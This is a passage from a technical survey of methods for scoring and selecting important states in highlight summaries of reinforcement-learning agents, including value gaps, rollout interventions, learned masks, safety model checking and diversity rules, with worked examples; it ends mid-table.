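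A weak agent can have a small gap between its action values for two reasons. The first is an ordinary error about an untried action. A robot that has never fallen may value the fourth action at 8, like the others, and so have a gap near zero beside the stairs. The second is that the agent does badly whichever action it takes. If a robot is so clumsy that it falls down the stairs within a few steps whatever it does first, all four actions are worth about −40 under its policy, and the gap is correctly close to zero. The viewer therefore won't see the stairwell, even though this robot needs help there.

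### Averaging several estimates

If K value functions have independent errors, averaging their action values divides the standard deviation of the error by √K. With s = 5 and K = 25, the lift's expected gap falls from 10.3 to 2.06. Averaging the 25 gaps instead would leave the lift's expected gap at 10.3, because each function's maximum still tends to be too high and its minimum too low. This would make the scores vary less, so the fork would more reliably rank above the lift, but a fixed threshold would still be misleading.

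Amir and Amir proposed, but didn't test, combining several agents' importance values, which would average the gaps. This could help with a weak agent, since more skilled ones may recognise dangers that it misses. It also changes what the summary is about, because each agent's values depend on how that agent would act afterwards. The clumsy robot's manager would learn where falls are avoidable for a competent robot. Amitai and Amir's disagreement method uses two agents' values to compare where their paths end, rather than to average importance.

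Using several value functions for one agent avoids this change of subject, but training them on the same data gives them common errors that averaging can't remove. Some ensembles take the lowest estimate instead of the average. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) shows that the number of value functions can then shift the bias from overestimation to underestimation and reduce the variance. This is useful in training but risky for highlights, because taking the minimum makes neglected actions look even worse, which widens the best-minus-worst gap. If two estimates of a neglected action each have an error of 20, the lower one is about 11 too low on average, compared with about 0.6 for a well-tried action with an error of 1.

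The score itself could also use the idea behind double Q-learning, with one value function picking the best and worst actions and a second supplying their values. If the two functions' errors were independent, the lift's expected gap would be zero. But a single measurement would have a standard deviation of 7.1, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary gap, so picking the top few of thousands of states would still turn up false alarms. Nobody seems to have tried this for highlights.

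### Measuring returns by rollouts

With a simulator, we can estimate an action's value by forcing the agent to take it, letting the agent play on, and averaging the returns over repeated runs, called rollouts, instead of relying on learned values. Rollouts show what untried actions lead to. They wouldn't help with the clumsy robot, which falls in every rollout, or with a badly chosen reward, unless the manager scores the runs with a better one. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) proposes learning a criticality score from rollouts for agents that imitate demonstrations and have no reward signal.

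The main obstacle to estimating values with rollouts is the number required. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, reducing the standard error to 1 takes 400 rollouts per action, or 1,600 for a state with four actions. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) used 2,048 rollouts to establish the true value of each of 256 state-action pairs, more than half a million in total. A sensible compromise is to shortlist perhaps 50 states using the learned values and rescore only those with rollouts. This catches states wrongly shortlisted as important, but it can't recover important states left off the list.

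Using the same random events for every action makes the comparison much more precise. When Moghaddasi used independent events for the two versions of a single step, the variance of the measured effect was 934 times larger. The benefit was smaller over whole episodes. For one critic, even 256 replays per action left too much noise to rank an agent's actions.

### Training again from another seed

An easier check is to retrain the agent with a different random seed and see whether the same states rank highest. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) ran a similar test on language-processing models and found that 40% to 60% of the most important units in their explanations differed between seeds. Those models were not reinforcement learning agents, so the result only suggests that importance rankings for agents may also be unstable.

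For agents, a new seed usually also produces a new policy. A state may be important under one policy but not another, so rankings can change even without errors in the value estimates. To isolate the errors, one should keep the policy fixed and retrain only the critic, as *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* did when comparing two ways of training critics. Even stable rankings can be wrong, because critics trained on data in which the robot never takes the stairs may all rate the stairwell as harmless.

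No study seems to have measured how much a highlight summary changes when the value estimates do. A fairly simple experiment would be to freeze a Pac-Man agent, train ten critics for it from different seeds, build a five-clip summary with each, and count how many clips show the same situations across the summaries.

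## Testing importance by changing the agent's action

Rollouts can also score a state's importance directly, by comparing what follows the agent's own action with what follows a replacement. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, define the effect of a decision as

effect = E[return with the agent's own action at step t] − E[return with a random action at step t]

For an agent that always takes its best action, this measure is the gap between the best action's value and the average action's value, apart from discounting, but it comes from simulated runs instead of learned values.

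Testing each state separately takes many runs. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) use fewer runs by changing several decisions in each one and then working out which changes were associated with failure.

### A method from software debugging

Programmers face a similar problem when a program fails some of its tests and they have to find the faulty line. Fault localisation ranks the lines by comparing how often each one runs in failed and in successful tests. Pouget and colleagues apply this to an agent's decisions. They need a simulator, a policy they can query, a default action (usually "repeat the previous action"), and a condition that each run either passes or fails, such as reaching a minimum reward. In large environments they also need a rule for treating similar states as one. The procedure is as follows:

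1. When the agent first reaches a state in a run, mark the state with a fixed probability, 0.2 in most of the experiments.
2. In marked states, the agent takes the default action. In all others it follows its policy. A state keeps its status until the run ends.
3. Record whether the run passed.
4. After many runs, count the passes and failures for each state, with the default action and with the agent's own.

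Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 such runs, each passing through both the corridor and the bridge:

| State | Default action, failed | Default action, passed | Own action, failed | Own action, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: narrow bridge | 160 | 40 | 80 | 720 |
| A: open corridor | 48 | 152 | 192 | 608 |

Many runs fail because of changes made elsewhere, but these failures are equally common whatever the robot did in the corridor. One of the four scores that Pouget and colleagues use, called Tarantula, compares the share of failed runs that had the default action, F, with the share of passed runs that had it, P:

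score = F / (F + P)

In the corridor both shares are 0.2, so the score is 0.5, which means no association. On the bridge they are 0.67 and 0.05, and the score is 0.93. (The paper's printed definitions count runs with the agent's own action instead. Read literally, they would give the bridge 0.26 and rank it below the corridor, so presumably the code counts the other way round.)

Pouget and colleagues checked a ranking by letting the agent take its own action only in the top-ranked states and the default action everywhere else. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, it recovered 90% of its original reward by taking its own action in 31% of the states. It needed 65% with states added in random order. In Pong, it needed 21% with the ranking and 79% with random order. With the ranking, agents reached 90% of their original reward in 17 of 23 Atari games.

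These percentages make the pruned agents seem simpler than they are, because the restored states were often the ones the agent visited most. In 13 of the 17 games, the agent still used its own action in more than 80% of its steps. In Space Invaders, for example, 30% of the states accounted for 93% of the steps. The result was better in CartPole, where the agent used its own action in 22% of the steps. The comparison also slightly favours fault localisation, because it uses whichever of the four scores did best at each point.

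Computing a ranking took 5,000 runs and about ten minutes for CartPole. For each Atari game, it took 500 or 1,000 runs (the paper gives both figures) and 20 to 36 minutes. Some games needed more runs. In Boxing, 75% of the states the agent later met had not come up during the ranking, so the agent took the default action in them and recovered only 30% of its performance.

McNamee and Chockler used 20 small mazes with lava to test their direct estimate of each decision's effect. Overall, it worked about as well as fault localisation.

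### Training a network to find the unimportant steps

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second neural network, the mask, while the agent itself stays fixed. At each step the mask network receives the state and outputs 0 or 1. With 0, the agent's action goes ahead. With 1, a random different action replaces it. Training looks for a mask that changes the return as little as possible,

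minimise |E[return of the agent] − E[return of the masked agent]|

while still replacing at least a set share of the actions. A state's importance is the probability that the mask network leaves the agent's action alone. The method needs a simulator and the agent's answers to queries, but not its values or the inside of its policy network.

Training the mask took between 800 steps, for CartPole, and 80 million, for StarCraft II, plus 500 runs to measure the agent's normal return. After that, scoring a state requires no simulation. Over ten games, the masked agent's return differed from the original by 5% on average and by 15% at most. However, a mask that replaced no actions would also do well on this measure, with a difference of zero. A term in the training objective is supposed to prevent such a mask, but its weight was zero in five of the ten games, including CartPole, where the difference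 was 0.00%.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplified the training. If random actions are never better on average than the agent's own, masking can't raise the return, so the mask only has to maximise

return of the masked agent + α × number of replaced actions

This cut training time by 16.8% on average and identified critical steps about as well. The assumption is less safe for a poor agent, because a random action might well help it. In the earlier *StateMask* experiments, simply maximising the masked agent's return worked less well for poorly trained agents.

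The bonus α sets the threshold for replacing an action. With α = 1, and treating each step separately, the best mask replaces the delivery robot's action wherever a random one would reduce the return by less than 1. It therefore replaces the action in the corridor and the jammed lift, and keeps it in the other three places. Because the mask makes each choice with probability 1, the fork and the bridge get the same score. In theory, then, a mask is good at separating important steps from unimportant ones, but not at ranking the important ones. Any ranking among them would have to come from incomplete training.

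*RICE* also uses the mask to help agents learn, by restarting part of their training from the states the mask marks as most critical. In a driving task, this raised the agent's score from 10.3 to 17.0, compared with 11.7 when the restart states were random. Cheng and colleagues point out that practising in a critical state achieves little if the agent already acts perfectly there.

Maliha and Hougen (2025) extend the method to several agents in *MAGIC-MASK*. Each agent has its own mask, and the agents share the states where they have already tried random actions. Liu (2023) avoids the simulator in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* by training one network to predict the return from a video, then masking parts of the video to see which ones the prediction depends on. The results depend on the predictor's accuracy, so errors in learned estimates are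 again a problem.

### Importance from a model of the environment

If the environment's rules are fully known, a computer can work out the effect of every action without running the agent. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, do this to test whether an agent is safe. They start with a complete Markov decision process, a safety rule such as "never touch the lava", the probability with which the agent must obey it, and a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. The importance of a state is

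importance(s) = max p(s, a) − min p(s, a)

where p(s, a) is the probability of staying safe after action a if every later action is as safe as possible. Testing then proceeds in rounds:

1. For each state, compute the highest and lowest probability of staying safe, over all the policies still possible.
2. If even the lowest probability is good enough, the state is proved safe. If even the highest is too low, the state is a failure.
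3. Ask the agent what it would do in the most important states.
4. Delete the actions it did not choose from the model, and start again.

Suppose a wrong move beside the stairwell or on the bridge always makes the delivery robot fall, and it can't fall anywhere else. Those two places have an importance of 1, and all others have an importance of 0. If the robot chooses the right move in both, checking those two choices is enough to prove that it never falls.

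This score has the same form as the gap between the best and the worst action, but it assumes safe behaviour afterwards instead of the agent's usual behaviour. The stairwell therefore starts at the top of the clumsy robot's list, even though its gap is near zero under the robot's own values. The first round's list is the same for every agent, which could help someone compare two agents in the same situations. Later rounds depend on the agent. Once the agent has given a fatal answer in one state, the states just before that one become more important, because they are now the last chance to avoid the accident.

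In a maze of 196 states with lava and slippery tiles, 33 questions were enough to classify every state for one agent, and 145 were safe and 51 were failures. Asking in random order took almost one question per state. In a drone-flying task with 25,517 states, testing at the lowest wind setting took about 270 seconds with the ranking and 1,790 without it. At the two highest settings, the tests found 15 and 775 states, respectively, where the drone's policy was unsafe although a safe policy existed.

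An Atari skiing game with about 2.2 million states was impractical to test in full, so Pranger and colleagues grouped similar important states and tested a fifth of each group. This needed up to five times fewer tests and, with the smallest groups, reduced the time from 127 minutes to 86. However, sampling can't prove safety, since an untested state in a group may be unsafe. Even full testing proves things only about a model of the environment, and few real environments have one.

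### A replay test for any score

Changing the agent's action can also test importance scores that are computed without interventions. If the states that a score ranks highest affect the outcome, random actions there should lower performance more than random actions in the same number of other states. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such a test in six environments. In a simulated sumo match, the agent normally failed 65% of the time. Random actions in randomly chosen states raised the failure rate to 68%, and random actions in the states that a critical-state selector picked raised it to 88%.

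Cheng and colleagues used a version that they took from earlier work. For each of 500 recorded runs, they ranked the steps by the score under test and found the longest unbroken stretch within the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. They replayed the run up to that stretch, had the agent act at random throughout it, and then returned control to the policy. If the reward changes by d, the largest possible change is D, and the stretch covers l of the run's L steps, then

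fidelity = log(|d| / D) − log(l / L)

The learned mask scored higher than the best-minus-average gap, the level of the state value, and an older statistical method in all ten games. A related experiment interfered with the agent at the 10% of steps that each score ranked highest. The table gives the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points:

| Game | Learned mask | Best minus average | State value |
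|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −84.9 | −36.2 | −0.4 |
| Breakthrough | −88.7 | −18.9 | −18.0 |
| Connect 4 | −35.4 | −22.6 | −26.3 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.9 | −28.9 | −14.8 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −28.4 | −28.3 | −24.6 |
| StarCraft II | −83.0 | −72.0 | −77.3 |

In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one simulated runner tries to get past another, the three scores were nearly tied once the attack covered 30% of the steps, and in StarCraft II they were exactly tied. The choice of score therefore matters most when only a few steps can be picked, as in a highlight summary.

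The results are still weaker evidence against value gaps than they look. The mask learned from random action replacements, so its training closely matched the test, which also replaces actions at random. In at least four games the agents had no action values, so the researchers had to approximate them to compute the gap. They also cite *HIGHLIGHTS* as a source for the state-value method, but *HIGHLIGHTS* uses the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. They did not test that gap, the gap between the best and second-best actions, or policy entropy.

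The formula favours scores whose top steps are scattered. If one score's longest stretch of top steps in a 100-step run is 2 steps, and random actions there lose 20% of the possible reward, its fidelity is log(0.2/0.02) = 2.3. If another score's longest stretch is 20 steps, and random actions there lose all of the possible reward, its fidelity is only log(1/0.2) = 1.6. State values change slowly from one step to the next, so their top steps tend to form long stretches. *RICE* uses a window of fixed length, which is fairer. Both versions ignore the sign of d, so a step where a random action would have raised the reward counts as much as one where it would have lowered it.

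Shen and colleagues found a link between high entropy and criticality in language-model agents, which is the closest thing to a comparison for entropy. They then used entropy in place of measured criticality during training.

### Simulators, replacements and combined effects

All these tests except model checking and the video method need an environment that can be run repeatedly with the agent's actions overridden. The fidelity test must also return the environment to a particular moment. Replaying the recorded actions does this only if the environment is deterministic or the simulator also restores its random events. *RICE* notes that most agents train in a simulator, but an agent that learned from logs of real deliveries might not have one.

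The result depends on the replacement action, just as a gap depends on which action the best one is compared with. In a maze, Pouget and colleagues used "repeat the previous action" as the replacement and found that turns scored higher than steps along a straight line. This follows largely from the choice of replacement, because an agent walking straight was going to repeat its previous action anyway. When they switched to a random action, the share of CartPole steps in which the agent needed its own action rose from 22% to 61%, and in three Atari games the agent no longer recovered 90% of its reward. They conclude that the choice of replacement doesn't change their overall findings. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that the same states ranked highest with both replacements.

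*Where Small Mistakes Matter* replaces the expert's action with the worst action within a fixed distance of it. If the expert's action succeeds 90% of the time and the worst nearby action succeeds 20% of the time, the state's criticality is 0.7, ignoring discounting. The measure suits a slightly inaccurate robot arm, and it excludes absurd actions such as throwing the parcel. It would miss a fork where the wrong route requires a completely different command.

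Some decisions matter only in combination. Suppose the delivery robot passes the recipient's desk twice and can hand over the parcel either time. Changing only one decision does no harm, so a test that changes the action in one state at a time gives both a score of zero. Fault localisation does better because, with a marking probability of 0.2, a fifth of the runs with the first handover changed also have the second one changed, and those runs fail. A mask could safely replace either handover but not both, so it would mark one as critical and the other as unimportant, and the choice might depend on chance in training. Cheng and colleagues also mention that a helpful step and a harmful one can cancel out, so that a mask replaces both and the return stays the same.

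Combined effects also complicate the results for pruned agents. Restoring the agent's own action in one more state sometimes lowered the reward, because it led the agent into states where it still used the default action. Pouget and colleagues therefore report the best result with a given share of states *or fewer*, which hides these drops.

### Important steps that tell a viewer little

A step can decide the outcome without helping a viewer understand the agent. Pouget and colleagues compared a good CartPole agent with one whose training was stopped early. The two chose the same action in 80% of the states ranked in the top tenth by importance, but in only about 64% of all states. Apparently the weaker agent had learned the most important decisions first. A viewer who saw only the top-ranked states would have trouble telling the agents apart, although the good one balanced the pole about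 twice as long.

The steps after a decision can be worth showing even when the agent's actions no longer affect the outcome. In the penalty shoot-out game Kick-And-Defend, the mask marked the moment of the kick as critical and the ball's flight as unimportant. In a StarCraft II game, it marked the opening moves as important and gave low importance to the final assault, because the enemy army was already beaten and the agent's units attack automatically. A clip of the kick that ended before the ball reached the goal would be a poor highlight, so a summary built on these scores needs some footage after each key state, as in *HIGHLIGHTS*.

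The evidence from user studies is limited. Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people videos of Kick-And-Defend with the critical steps marked by four different methods, and asked which best matched their intuition. The mask was clearly preferred, chosen by 71% for a near-optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But participants did not have to predict what the agent would do or pick the better of two agents, and other studies have found that people's preferences are a poor guide to how much they understood. Pouget and colleagues did no user study, but cite research in which fault-localisation tools helped professional programmers find bugs, a task where the user can read the faulty line and change it.

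## Keeping the highlights from repeating one another

Similar states get similar importance scores, so the top of a ranking tends to fill up with near-duplicates. A summary of the delivery robot that showed visits in order of their best-minus-worst gap would start with the bridge in clip 251 and the fork in clip 291.

HIGHLIGHTS can select the stairwell again in the next run, even with its 50-state break. The selection rule has to compare the candidates with one another to produce variety.

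### HIGHLIGHTS-DIV

Amir and Amir proposed a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Where plain HIGHLIGHTS compares a new state with the lowest-scoring clip in the summary, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does the following:

1. Find the key state s′ in the summary that is most similar to the new state s.
2. Compare I(s) with I(s′).
3. If I(s) is higher, replace the clip of s′ with a clip of s. Otherwise, leave the summary as it is.

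A low-scoring clip can therefore stay unless a higher-scoring state arrives and the clip is its closest match. The first few states presumably enter without any comparison, as in plain HIGHLIGHTS.

The result depends on the order in which states arrive. Suppose the summary has room for two clips, and the robot passes the stairwell twice, with scores of 48 and 47, and the bridge once, with a score of 29:

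| Order of arrival | Closest match for the third state | Final summary |
|---|---|---|
| Stairwell 48, stairwell 47, bridge 29 | A stairwell clip, which scores higher | Two stairwell clips |
| Bridge 29, stairwell 48, stairwell 47 | Stairwell 48, which scores higher | Bridge and stairwell |

In the first case, the algorithm discards the bridge even though the summary contains nothing like it, because the closest match has a higher score. Some clip is always the closest match, however different it is.

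With only two kinds of state, the rule keeps the variety already in the summary but rarely adds any. Once both kinds are in the summary, each new state competes only with its own kind, so the number of clips of each kind never changes. If the robot's 250 stairwell visits and 40 bridge visits arrived in random order, with nothing else in the log, there would be about a 47% chance that the first five all showed the stairwell, in which case the bridge would never appear.

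Dull clips at the start make this less likely. If the summary began with five clips of the corridor, the bridge would easily replace one of them. But the rule can also remove the wrong clip. Suppose the summary holds the corridor, with a score of 0.5, and the fork, with a score of 6.5. If the bridge looks more like the fork than the corridor, it replaces the fork, and the corridor stays.

Huber and colleagues avoided these problems by recording 10,000 steps before selecting any clips. They went through the states from the highest score down and skipped any state too similar to one already in the summary, including the states shown before and after each key state. To set the cut-off, they measured the similarity of every pair among 1,000 random states and treated the closest 3% of pairs as too similar. They chose 3% by looking at samples until they saw no obvious duplicates. They describe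 this method as equivalent to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, but it would select both the stairwell and the bridge whichever the agent reached first.

### The second Pac-Man experiment

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in their second experiment, with 48 participants. The agents and the task were the same as in the first, but HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries replaced the opening clips.

Variety helped with the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 episodes. The odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with plain highlights (p = 0.007). If half of the viewers were right with plain highlights, for example, about 81% would be right with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The two methods did not differ significantly on the other two comparisons. Across all three, the odds of a correct choice were 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with random clips, and 3.06 times as high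 with plain highlights as with random clips.

The 4.2 figure may be somewhat too high, because participants did worse with plain highlights on the hardest pair than participants in the first experiment did. Amir and Amir argue that inattention doesn't explain this, since inattentive participants should have done worse with both kinds of summary. The difference also stayed significant when they pooled the plain-highlights data from both experiments, though they don't report the size of the pooled difference.

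A bigger worry is that the advantage may rest on only a few clips. People often explained their choice by saying that the weakest agent's summary showed Pac-Man being eaten, or that the other agent's summary showed Pac-Man eating ghosts. The 400-episode agent presumably gets eaten sometimes too, so a different set of simulated games might have put a death in its summary. Making several summaries of each agent would show how much of the effect was luck.

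People were also more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with plain highlights on the hardest and easiest pairs, although accuracy on the easiest pair did not differ significantly. When asked which summary was more helpful, they leaned towards the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary for the 400-episode agent (p = 0.1) and had no preference for the strongest agent. Admoni and colleagues describe the method as a standard benchmark for video summaries.

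### The largest distance times the smallest

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* uses a rule that considers the whole set of clips. Let d(sᵢ, sⱼ) be the distance between two key states, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When the summary already has k clips and another candidate arrives, the rule drops one of the k + 1 so that the remaining clips have the highest value of

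max d(sᵢ, sⱼ) × min d(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Suppose a summary has room for three clips, and distance is the difference in game score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The current clips have scores of 0, 0.1 and 1, and the new candidate has 0.5:

| Clip dropped | Largest distance | Smallest distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

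The rule drops the clip at 0.1 and keeps those at 0, 0.5 and 1. Importance or interestingness only affects which states become candidates and isn't part of the formula. The formula uses only the largest and smallest distances. If the summary holds two pairs of identical clips, the product is zero whichever clip is removed, so the rule can't be used to identify a useful new clip.

Sequeira and Gervasio measured the distance between clips in their Frogger study by the difference in game score because they wanted clips from different stages of the game. When distance depends on a single number like this, the rule always keeps the candidates with the lowest and highest numbers, apart from ties. This happens because dropping the neighbour of an extreme clip leaves distances at least as large as dropping the extreme clip itself. A summary of an agent's frequent states therefore includes both the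 lowest-scoring and highest-scoring candidate moments, and the highest may come from an unusually good game.

The same distance can work well for one agent and badly for another. For example, the agent that feared water never reached a lilypad. If most points come from lilypads, its game score hardly changed, so there was little variation in score for the rule to use.

### Clusters of critical states

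Huang and colleagues first selected the most critical 10% of their 10,000 recorded steps, then divided the states from those steps into ten clusters for variety. Their clustering method, k-means++, starts with ten centres that tend to be far apart. It assigns each state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats both operations. They measured the distance between states using the last hidden layer of the agent's neural network, the final set of internal numbers before the output. The summary showed the most critical state in each cluster.

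The order of arrival no longer matters, although the random choice of starting centres can. The initial cut matters more. In the delivery robot's log, the top 10% is 100 visits. If visits are scored by the gap between the best and average actions, the top 100 are all 40 visits to the bridge and 60 of the visits to the stairwell, so the fork can't appear. If they are scored by the gap between the best and worst actions, all 100 are visits to the stairwell, and the ten clusters would give ten highlights of the same place. Keeping the top 40% would include visits to the fork under either score.

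Another option is to select the most typical members of each cluster instead of the most extreme one. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) does this for written summaries. It turns each state into a list of simple properties, clusters the lists, and keeps the most common lists in each cluster until they cover a set share of it. If four lists occur 60, 25, 10 and 5 times and the share is 80%, it keeps the first two. It then describes the cluster using only the properties that the kept lists have in common. This suits a reader who wants to know what usually happens, but it would leave out a rare and dangerous variant.

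### What counts as different

All these rules need a measure of distance, and the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of rule. Suppose the robot's first clip shows a stairwell on the ground floor in the morning. One candidate for the second clip shows another stairwell, four floors up, in the afternoon. The other shows the bridge, a few metres from the first stairwell and a minute later. Measuring distance in space or time favours the second stairwell, while measuring it by type of hazard favours the bridge. Comparing camera images could favour either, since afternoon light may make a stairwell look quite different.

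For states described by a list of features, Amir and Amir suggest Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences in feature values. Features with large numbers then dominate the distance. For example, a battery level from 0 to 100 would outweigh a feature that is 1 beside a stairwell and 0 elsewhere. *PGDG* (2026), a method for generating training data for two-armed robots, avoids this by first scaling positions and orientations to similar ranges.

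Huber and colleagues compared states by the Euclidean distance between raw screen images, with 28,224 numbers per state. A ghost beside Pac-Man changes few of these numbers, so two frames may count as near-copies even when Pac-Man is safe in one and about to die in the other. The same chase in two corners of the maze may also count as two different situations.

Features from the agent's own network leave out such surface differences, but they also leave out important differences the agent hasn't learned. If a driving agent's network doesn't distinguish red lights from green ones, clustering on its hidden layer will tend to put both in the same group, and the viewer may see only one of them.

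Another option is to compare what happens to the agent from each state onwards. For a fixed policy in a predictable environment, such a distance can take the form

d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ d(s′, t′)

where r(s) and r(t) are the next rewards, and s′ and t′ are the next states. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) trained a neural network to estimate a behavioural distance and applied it to Atari agents. In Space Invaders, it picked up events such as the destruction of an alien, beyond simple differences between pixels. The frames furthest from the start of the game were typically those where the agent was about to be killed.

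The formula accounts for only the actions the agent takes, which limits its use for highlights. A robot that always crosses the bridge safely may collect about the same rewards afterwards as it does from the corridor. The formula would then treat the bridge and the corridor as near-copies, although a wrong step is disastrous only on the bridge.

Comparing key states can also miss repetition in the rest of a clip, so Amir and Amir suggest measuring diversity over complete trajectories. Amitai and Amir instead set hard limits on overlap, so that clips cannot share a start or end state and can have only a limited number of states in common. These limits catch overlapping footage but not two separate events that look alike. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) groups trajectories by driving strategy in a method for teaching people a robot's goals.

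### Searching for varied runs

A log can't supply variety that the agent never produced. *REACT* (2024) therefore searches for starting positions that make the agent behave in different ways. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method and score each complete run τ against the set T of runs already kept:

F(τ, T) = global diversity + smallest difference in (local diversity, certainty)

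Global diversity is the distance to the nearest kept run, divided by the largest possible distance. The distance between two runs is the average distance from each state in either run to the closest state in the other. Local diversity is the share of all positions that the run visits, and certainty is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took. The second term treats local diversity and certainty as coordinates and measures the distance to the nearest kept run. A run therefore scores higher when its combination of the two is unlike those already in the set, whether its certainty is high or low.

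The search encodes each starting position as a bit string. In each of 40 generations, it makes new positions by flipping bits and combining existing strings, runs the agent from them, and keeps the runs with the highest scores. The printed algorithm scores each run only once, against the set at that moment, so the order of scoring matters here as well.

This score does not measure what is at stake in a decision. The distance uses only the agent's position and ignores the order of states, so a robot's walk down a corridor and its walk back have a distance of zero.

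Altmann and colleagues tested the method on an agent in an 11-by-11 grid, trained from a single starting position and stopped early so that it would still make mistakes. In grid worlds, the selected runs had higher "fidelity" than runs from random starts. Fidelity is the average gap between a run's return and the mean, with longer runs counting for more. It measures how much the returns vary, not how well a viewer would understand the agent. For well-trained agents in continuous control, searching directly for high fidelity worked better than using the combined score. *REACT* does not test whether the runs help people, on the grounds that this depends on the task.

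### Balancing importance against coverage

Strict rules against repetition eventually fill the summary with unimportant clips. If Huber and colleagues' rule treated every visit to the same place as a duplicate, each of the robot's five clips would show a different place. Two would show the corridor and the jammed lift, where the choice of action hardly matters, instead of another visit to the stairwell.

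A determinantal point process offers a more gradual trade. It is a probability distribution over sets that makes similar items less likely to occur together. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) uses one to choose training examples for language models. The method builds a matrix L with the quality of each item on the diagonal and the similarities elsewhere, and makes the probability of a set proportional to the determinant of its part of the matrix. For two items this is

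LᵢᵢLⱼⱼ − LᵢⱼLⱼᵢ

To apply this to highlights, one could put the importance I on the diagonal and set Lᵢⱼ = S√(IᵢIⱼ), where S is the similarity from 0 to 1. A pair of clips then scores IᵢIⱼ(1 − S²). Suppose S is 0.95 for two visits to the same place and 0.1 for different places. With one stairwell clip already chosen, the options for the second are:

| Second clip | Importance | Score of the pair |
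|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 29 | 1,378 |
| Fork | 6.5 | 309 |
| Stairwell again | 48 | 225 |
| Corridor | 0.5 | 24 |

The bridge and fork clips rank above a second stairwell clip, but the corridor clip does not. Adding the best clip one at a time until there are five gives three stairwell clips, one bridge clip, and one fork clip.

Finding the best set exactly is computationally hard, but adding one item at a time gives a practical approximation. *PGDG* does this to choose varied robot trajectories for training. All its diagonal entries are 1, so it rewards only coverage. It computes similarity as exp(−distance²/2σ²), which gives 0.61 for two trajectories σ apart and 0.01 for two that are 3σ apart. σ is therefore another setting to choose, and it determines what counts as a repeat. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on highlights for people.

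### Losing track of what is common

Removing repeats also hides how often each situation occurs. In the robot's one-clip-per-place summary, the jammed lift and the corridor each take up a fifth of the footage, although the lift accounts for 1% of visits and the corridor for 60%. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the robot is often stuck.

Labeling each clip with its share of the full log could restore some of the information. After choosing the clips, a program could assign every state in the log to the most similar clip and print the resulting shares: 60% for the corridor, 25% for the stairwell, 10% for the fork, 4% for the bridge and 1% for the lift. The sizes of Huang and colleagues' clusters wouldn't give these shares, because the clusters contain only critical states. By their score, 40 of the robot's 100 most critical visits are to the bridge, ten times its share of the full log.

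## Observers who infer the agent's goals

A label showing that the corridor makes up 60% of the log doesn't let a building manager predict what the robot will do in a building it has never entered. The scores described so far select states that matter to the agent or stand out in its experience. One can instead choose the clips from which a particular viewer could best predict the agent's behaviour. This requires an observer model, a computational model of how the viewer generalises from the clips.

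The general problem is known as machine teaching, and it runs in the opposite direction from machine learning. A learner starts with examples and arrives at a model. A teacher starts with the model and looks for the cheapest set of examples that would lead a known learner to it. For an agent's behaviour, *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* writes the problem as

minimise effort(D) subject to π*(r(D)) = π*(r*)

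D is the set of demonstrations, and effort(D) may simply be their number. The agent's reward function is r*, the learner infers the reward function r(D) from D, and π*(r) is the best policy for a reward function r.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Engineers mostly use it to let machines learn goals from people, but people reason about one another in a similar way. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) gives the example of a manager who sees a new worker arrive on time every day, infers that the worker values punctuality, and expects the worker to be on time for other work events.

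The formula compares policies instead of rewards because, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, several reward functions can have the same best policy.

### Ruling out reward weights

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* applies this idea to a simulated self-driving car. The car's reward is a weighted sum of features:

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

The viewer knows the features φ, such as closeness to another car, but not their weights θ. In each situation, the car drives the path ξ with the highest total reward. The viewer starts with a belief P(θ) about the weights and updates it after every path by Bayes' rule:

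P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

P(ξ | θ) is the probability the viewer would assign to path ξ if the car had weights θ. The best examples most increase the probability the viewer assigns to the true weights, θ*. The method chooses the situations in which to place the car, so it isn't limited to those recorded in a log.

Under exact inference, P(ξ | θ) is 1 if no other path would earn more reward with weights θ, and 0 otherwise, so each example either eliminates a candidate θ or leaves it untouched.

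Suppose a car has to move into the right-hand lane and cares about two things. Each unit of delay costs 1, and each unit of closeness to another car costs *w*. The viewer thinks that *w* is 0.5, 1, 3 or 6, with equal probability, and the true value is 1. The table gives the closeness and delay that result from each choice:

| Situation | Merge at once | Slow down first | When merging at once is better |
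|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lane | 0 and 0 | 0 and 4 | Always |
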